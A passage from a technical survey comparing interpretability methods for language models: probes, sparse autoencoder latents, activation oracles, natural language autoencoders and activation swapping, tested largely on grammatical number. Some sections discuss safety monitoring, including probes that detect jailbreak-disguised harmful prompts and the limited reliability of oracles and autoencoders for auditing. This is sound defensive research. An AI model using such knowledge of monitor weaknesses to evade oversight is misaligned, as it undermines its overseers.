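| Fit the name | Target | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | Target | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Made up | Target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Made up | Both | not reported | 35 | 24 |
| Made up | Describing model | not reported | 37 | 27 |

Shuffling the attributes removed most of the fine-tuned model's success. When the describing models read a target that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the facts. The most damaging results are in the last two rows, where accuracy was no higher when the target had learned the facts than when it had never encountered them, so the answers must have come from the describing model.

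Some of the scores can be misleading. Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the describing model and counts as right if any attempt is right, so it has more chances to guess correctly. When both models knew the facts, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a describing model that had learned only the list of values would also score well above zero. The zeros for made-up attributes may be too low, because the describing model had to produce words it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are familiar.

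Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe learns the task itself applies even more to a describing model, which has learned much of the task before it receives a representation. The controls for a describing model resemble those for probes. Giving it only the text is like comparing BERT with static word embeddings, and pairing it with a target model that never learned the facts is like probing an untrained network. Shrinking the model helped with probes but is hardly practical here, because a describing model small enough to know nothing about the world would probably not describe anything well.

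The problem is even harder for grammar. A describing model that recovers the words "The keys to the cabinet" can infer from them that the subject is plural. Ruling this out would require a grammatical rule that only the target had learned, such as agreement in an artificial language.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test because the original data were not public. The facts were new to their describing models. In the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. This is some evidence that describing models can extract facts from a representation. The data contained too few examples of each attribute to train a linear probe, so it is unclear how much more information the representations held.

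Later work found the same weaknesses outside such tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles invent details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such paraphrasing by training oracles on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that are hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The answers became more specific, but capability improved only slightly, and oracles trained further on narrow tasks still did no better than simple linear probes.

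Sampling repeatedly and trusting only consistent answers helped more. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which left about a fifth of the cases. But this method can't filter out errors that the describing model makes every time, such as stereotypes.

### Turning the description back into a vector

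Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested descriptions of representations directly instead of using questions and answers. One language model describes a representation in text, and a second turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the representation accurately. The researchers measure accuracy by the share of variation rebuilt, as for sparse autoencoders. In three Claude models, this score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training and later rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so they were not written in a private code.

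The decoded texts still contained many false statements about the input, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual statements.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to pick out a representation and still describe it wrongly. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports them. True descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other representations. They won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of themselves that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%.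 Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims through changes to the method other than longer training. They also found that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

Grammatical terms in these descriptions call for particular caution. For the initial training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a model would need to predict the next words of a text, and they suggested "syntactic/structural constraints" as one kind of feature in their instructions. The describing model therefore learned to write about syntax from these examples, before any training that rewarded reconstruction.

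Editing the description would better test whether the target model uses the grammar described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's representation partway through a rhyming couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words. They turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's representation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. The vector might simply promote the word "mouse", but changing "reward" to "penalty" in another description also altered the model's choice between odd and even numbers, which the edit did not mention. (That second experiment was sensitive to small details and did not replicate on the public version of the model.) For "The keys to the cabinet", one could change "plural subject" to "singular subject" and see whether "is" becomes more likely than "are". The edit contains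 neither verb, so any effect could not come just from promoting a word in the edit.

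## The two approaches compared on the same questions

A latent's activation is a number computed for each token, so researchers can use it as a classifier and score it on the same labelled text as a probe. If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few latents should outperform one built on thousands of raw coordinates, at least when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

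### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on autoencoder latents with classifiers trained on the raw representation, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks include whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and kept the last token's representation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. For the latent probes, they passed this representation through a published autoencoder, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw representation, including a linear probe and an MLP.

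With so many methods, some latent probe will have the best test score on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method that did best on validation data and only then measured its test AUC. They compared the results with and without latent probes among the options. Under label noise and distribution shift, validation scores would be an unreliable basis for choosing a method, so they compared a latent probe directly with an ordinary linear one.

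| Condition | What varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Distribution shift | Test texts altered or translated, 8 datasets | Often worse |

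The practitioner chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks under ordinary conditions and for up to 40 in the harder conditions, so the latents often did well on validation data without improving the test results.

One latent failed under distribution shift because its response depended on the language of the text. The task was to recognize whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most to the English version and not at all to the French. Brinkmann and colleagues found latents for grammatical number that work across languages, so not all latents have this limitation, but we can't tell which ones do from a good score in one language.

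An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for latents. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they too used the highest activations, on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which latents did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes use the whole text as well, through a learned weighted average over tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%, which showed that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

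In the grammaticality task, one latent responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it differed from the dataset's labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single latent matched the majority more often than the 128-latent probe did, and much more often than the ordinary probe. But the latent and both probes had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse than the ordinary probe on the undisputed sentences. The judges were also language models, so they may misclassify the same sentences as the latent. In an earlier check, human judges had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

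### Detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder latents, a choice that might be expected to favour autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept. The test also included difficult negatives, which were texts that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river crossings, such a text might use "bridge" to mean the card game.

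| Method | Uses labelled examples? | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | No | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description closes about 90% of the gap to the best method. Most of the poor result in the last row therefore comes from descriptions that don't match what the latents respond to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to miss abstract concepts. A classifier that uses only word counts, ignoring word order and with no access to the model, does nearly as well as the probes, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which method would best detect a grammatical relation.

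The methods rank differently at steering, which means making the model express a concept in its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, the difference between averages 0.239, latents chosen by description 0.165 and linear probes 0.098. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This fits evidence from *CausalGym* that the direction that best predicts a property need not be the one that best controls the output.

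The gap between latents and simple averages is also large for choosing the language of a model's answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in which the difference between averages scored 84.5 when computed on raw representations and 42.3 on latents. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

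### Harmful requests in disguise

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied one task in more depth. The classifier had to recognize prompts from users with harmful intentions, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, texts written to get around a model's refusals. The final test used different prompt sources and jailbreaks from those in the training data. The researchers expected a probe on a few latents to do well there, because a probe with less freedom should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

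An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on this test. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Around 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt vectors also did worse on those prompts, by 0.048, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the relevant information. Training it further on conversations only reduced the gap to 0.039. The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

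Latents did help the team find a flaw in the data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw when a latent for punctuation separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones, but they could also find it without an autoencoder by running an ordinary probe over a large corpus and checking which tokens it responded to most.

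### What defenders of latents reply

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but think they concern the wrong use of latents. In all of them, the researcher names a concept in advance and the method has to detect or produce it. Peng and colleagues argue that latents are better suited to finding concepts nobody has named, for example by listing what predicts whether readers click on a headline. A probe can't produce such a list because it needs labels for each concept.

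This is a good argument for using autoencoders for exploration, but it doesn't favour them for most of what matters in grammar. Treebanks already label subjects, tense and number, so an ordinary probe is normally the better way to detect them. Latents are more useful where a model might group words in a way that no grammar describes. A researcher who finds such a group still has to show that it isn't a by-product of the autoencoder.

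Commenters on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by the lead researchers of the 113-task study, raised two more objections. The first was that even an ideal autoencoder might lose to an ordinary probe, because a task such as recognizing front-page headlines may not match any concept the model has. The second was that using one layer for every task may favour ordinary probes, which can combine many weak clues when the concept is clearer in another layer. One of the researchers agreed that the choice of layer somewhat favours probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

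*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides some evidence on the first objection because it uses artificial representations built from known features, so every target is a unit that an autoencoder is supposed to find. Linear probes still reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. (F1 is high only when a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms.) A mismatch between human categories and the model's can't explain this gap. But the probes had labels for every feature, and the test covered only the 4,096 most common ones.

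Newer autoencoders have not changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reran the 113 tasks and found only marginal improvements from a new design, although that design had clearly beaten older ones on another benchmark. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), where the task was to predict whether clinical trials would be completed, a probe on latents was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than one on neurons, but only 1.8 points more accurate than one on random directions (confidence interval −1.2 to 4.9). The small difference agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' results for partly random autoencoders.

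The defence has made the most progress on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, and on several sites the steering scores came close to *AxBench*'s result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting was still better. They kept only the 50 best matches per site, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled concepts without checking that the latents fitted them. The result therefore shows how well carefully chosen latents can steer, rather than how well a typical one does.

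*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests probes and autoencoders on combinations of features that never occurred together in training, and argues that both fail to generalize. A probe for plural subjects could likewise fail on a construction missing from its training treebank.

### What people learn from optimized images

None of these studies tests whether a person can predict a component's behaviour from its visualization. The best-known experiments that do concern image models, so they apply to text only by analogy. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people either images optimized for part of a network or the natural images that activated it most and least. The participants then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82%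 of the time with optimized images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The natural examples had an advantage because the new photographs were natural too. But a visualization is usually meant to help people predict responses to ordinary input. In the corresponding test for language, people would see either optimized text or corpus passages, then judge which of two new sentences activates a latent more. ADAPT's raters had an easier task because they had already seen the pattern.

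Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, showed that a visualization can be entirely misleading. They modified networks so that optimization produced arbitrary pictures while the networks' behaviour on natural images stayed the same. This is possible because optimized images can be distinguished from natural ones, so a network can process the two differently. They also found that unmodified networks process the two very differently. Baeumel and colleagues' optimized vectors for BERT, a language model, could be misleading for the same reason.

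### One question, four methods

The following hypothetical example applies four methods to grammatical number in "The keys to the cabinet are". All the outputs are invented. The model reads from left to right, and the analysis stops at "cabinet" because "are" would reveal that the subject is plural.

A direction or latent that seems to represent "plural subject" might instead detect a plural noun just before the verb, any plural noun, the ending "-s", or the word "keys". Four of these five possibilities give the same result on the original sentence. The table shows which of the five should respond by the end of each of six openings.

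| Opening | Plural subject | Plural nearest noun | Any plural noun | Ending "-s" | The word "keys" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The keys to the cabinets | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The key to the cabinets | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The key to the cabinet | no | no | no | no | no |
| The children near the cabinet | yes | no | yes | no | no |
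| The lock for the keys | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No two columns are the same, so the six openings together can separate the five explanations.

**A linear probe** returns a probability, perhaps 0.94 for "plural". Attractors are rare in its training data, so it may have learned to detect the number of the nearest noun. Such a probe would get the original sentence wrong, but one that detects any plural noun would get it right and fail only on openings such as "The key to the cabinets". The probe could also rely on word frequency, because most English nouns are more common in the singular. Testing it on nouns such as "parents", which is more common than "parent", would reveal this shortcut. Keeping the test nouns out of the training data prevents the probe from memorizing them, and selectivity shows how much it could have memorized.

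An optimized input for the same direction might be "keys keys those belongings keys". The repetition doesn't show that the direction represents the word "keys", because the search doesn't favour variety. Replacing "keys" with "children" and then with "key" would show whether the response depends on the word or on its number. The researcher should also repeat the search from several starting points and measure the activation on ordinary sentences. If the optimized text has an activation of 40, while "The keys to the cabinet" has 3.0 and "The key to the cabinet" has 2.9, the direction hardly distinguishes plural from singular in ordinary text, even though the optimized text looks plural.

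Corpus examples for a latent might include "the leaders of the party", "the results of the study" and "the keys to the house". A reader could easily label this latent "plural subjects", but every passage also fits "plural noun followed by a preposition", and the common nouns may appear only because they are common. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a grammatical latent should follow the grammatical contrast when the vocabulary changes, whereas a latent for a word need not. The six openings test this directly, and the test is better if many other nouns replace "keys" and "cabinet".

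A latent can also be inactive when the property is present. This happens in absorption, where a specialized latent encodes part of what a more general latent would otherwise encode. The autoencoder might have a latent for "keys" whose direction already includes plurality, so that the general plural latent is active on "letters" and "dogs" but not on "keys". The model could still represent the plural well in all three cases.

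An intervention on "The keys to the cabinet" replaces part of the representation at "cabinet" with the corresponding part from "The key to the cabinet". The probability of "are" might fall from 0.60 to 0.15 while that of "is" rises from 0.05 to 0.45. This is evidence that the inserted part affects the verb, but that part could carry the identity of the word "key" instead of its number. If it carries number, a part taken from "The sailor near the door" should work about as well. One taken from "The keys to the cabinets" should change little, unless the part carries the number of the nearest noun. The edit should also favour "has" over "have". If it affects only "is" and "are", it may just promote a word form.

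If the edit changes a single latent $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$, the researcher should use

$$h' = h + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction. Inserting the autoencoder's rebuilt vector instead would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to capture, and that loss could change the verb by itself.

Even an edit that passes these tests may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the swapped direction combines two parts. The first varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is normally dormant. The swap transfers the signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer. One can detect this by checking whether the part that affects the verb differs between singular and plural sentences when no edit is made.

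The table extends the comparison to the other methods. "Deletion" includes amnesic probing, and "decoded text" includes both reconstructed inputs and descriptions written by a second model.

| Method | Question it answers | Labels needed | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a simple classifier extract the property? | For every training example | Detects a correlated property or memorizes words | The property has a nonlinear form or is clearer in another layer | Control task, untrained model, attractor sentences |
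| Classifier on latents | Do a few latents identify a known property? | To choose and combine latents | A latent for one wording or for formatting | The autoencoder lost the information | Ordinary probe with the same labels, partly random autoencoder |
| Optimized input | What activates a component most? | None | A response that ordinary text never produces | The search gets stuck | Several starts, word substitutions, ordinary sentences |
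| Corpus examples | Which real passages activate a component most? | None | The corpus's topic or a common word looks like the cause | The corpus lacks the relevant cases, or another latent absorbs them | Other corpora, weaker activations, sentences that separate the explanations |
| Decoded text | Which inputs or descriptions fit a representation? | None for the property itself | The describing model supplies its own knowledge | A vague description or missing samples | Text-only baseline, target model that never learned the fact |
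| Deletion | Does the output depend on the property? | Usually for every example | The edit removes correlated information too | The model has another copy or rebuilds the property | Random edits of equal size, effects on unrelated properties |
| Swapping | Does this part carry the property to the output? | Matched pairs of inputs | The swap transfers a word or uses a dormant route | Another route carries the same information | Swaps from sentences with new words or with the same number |
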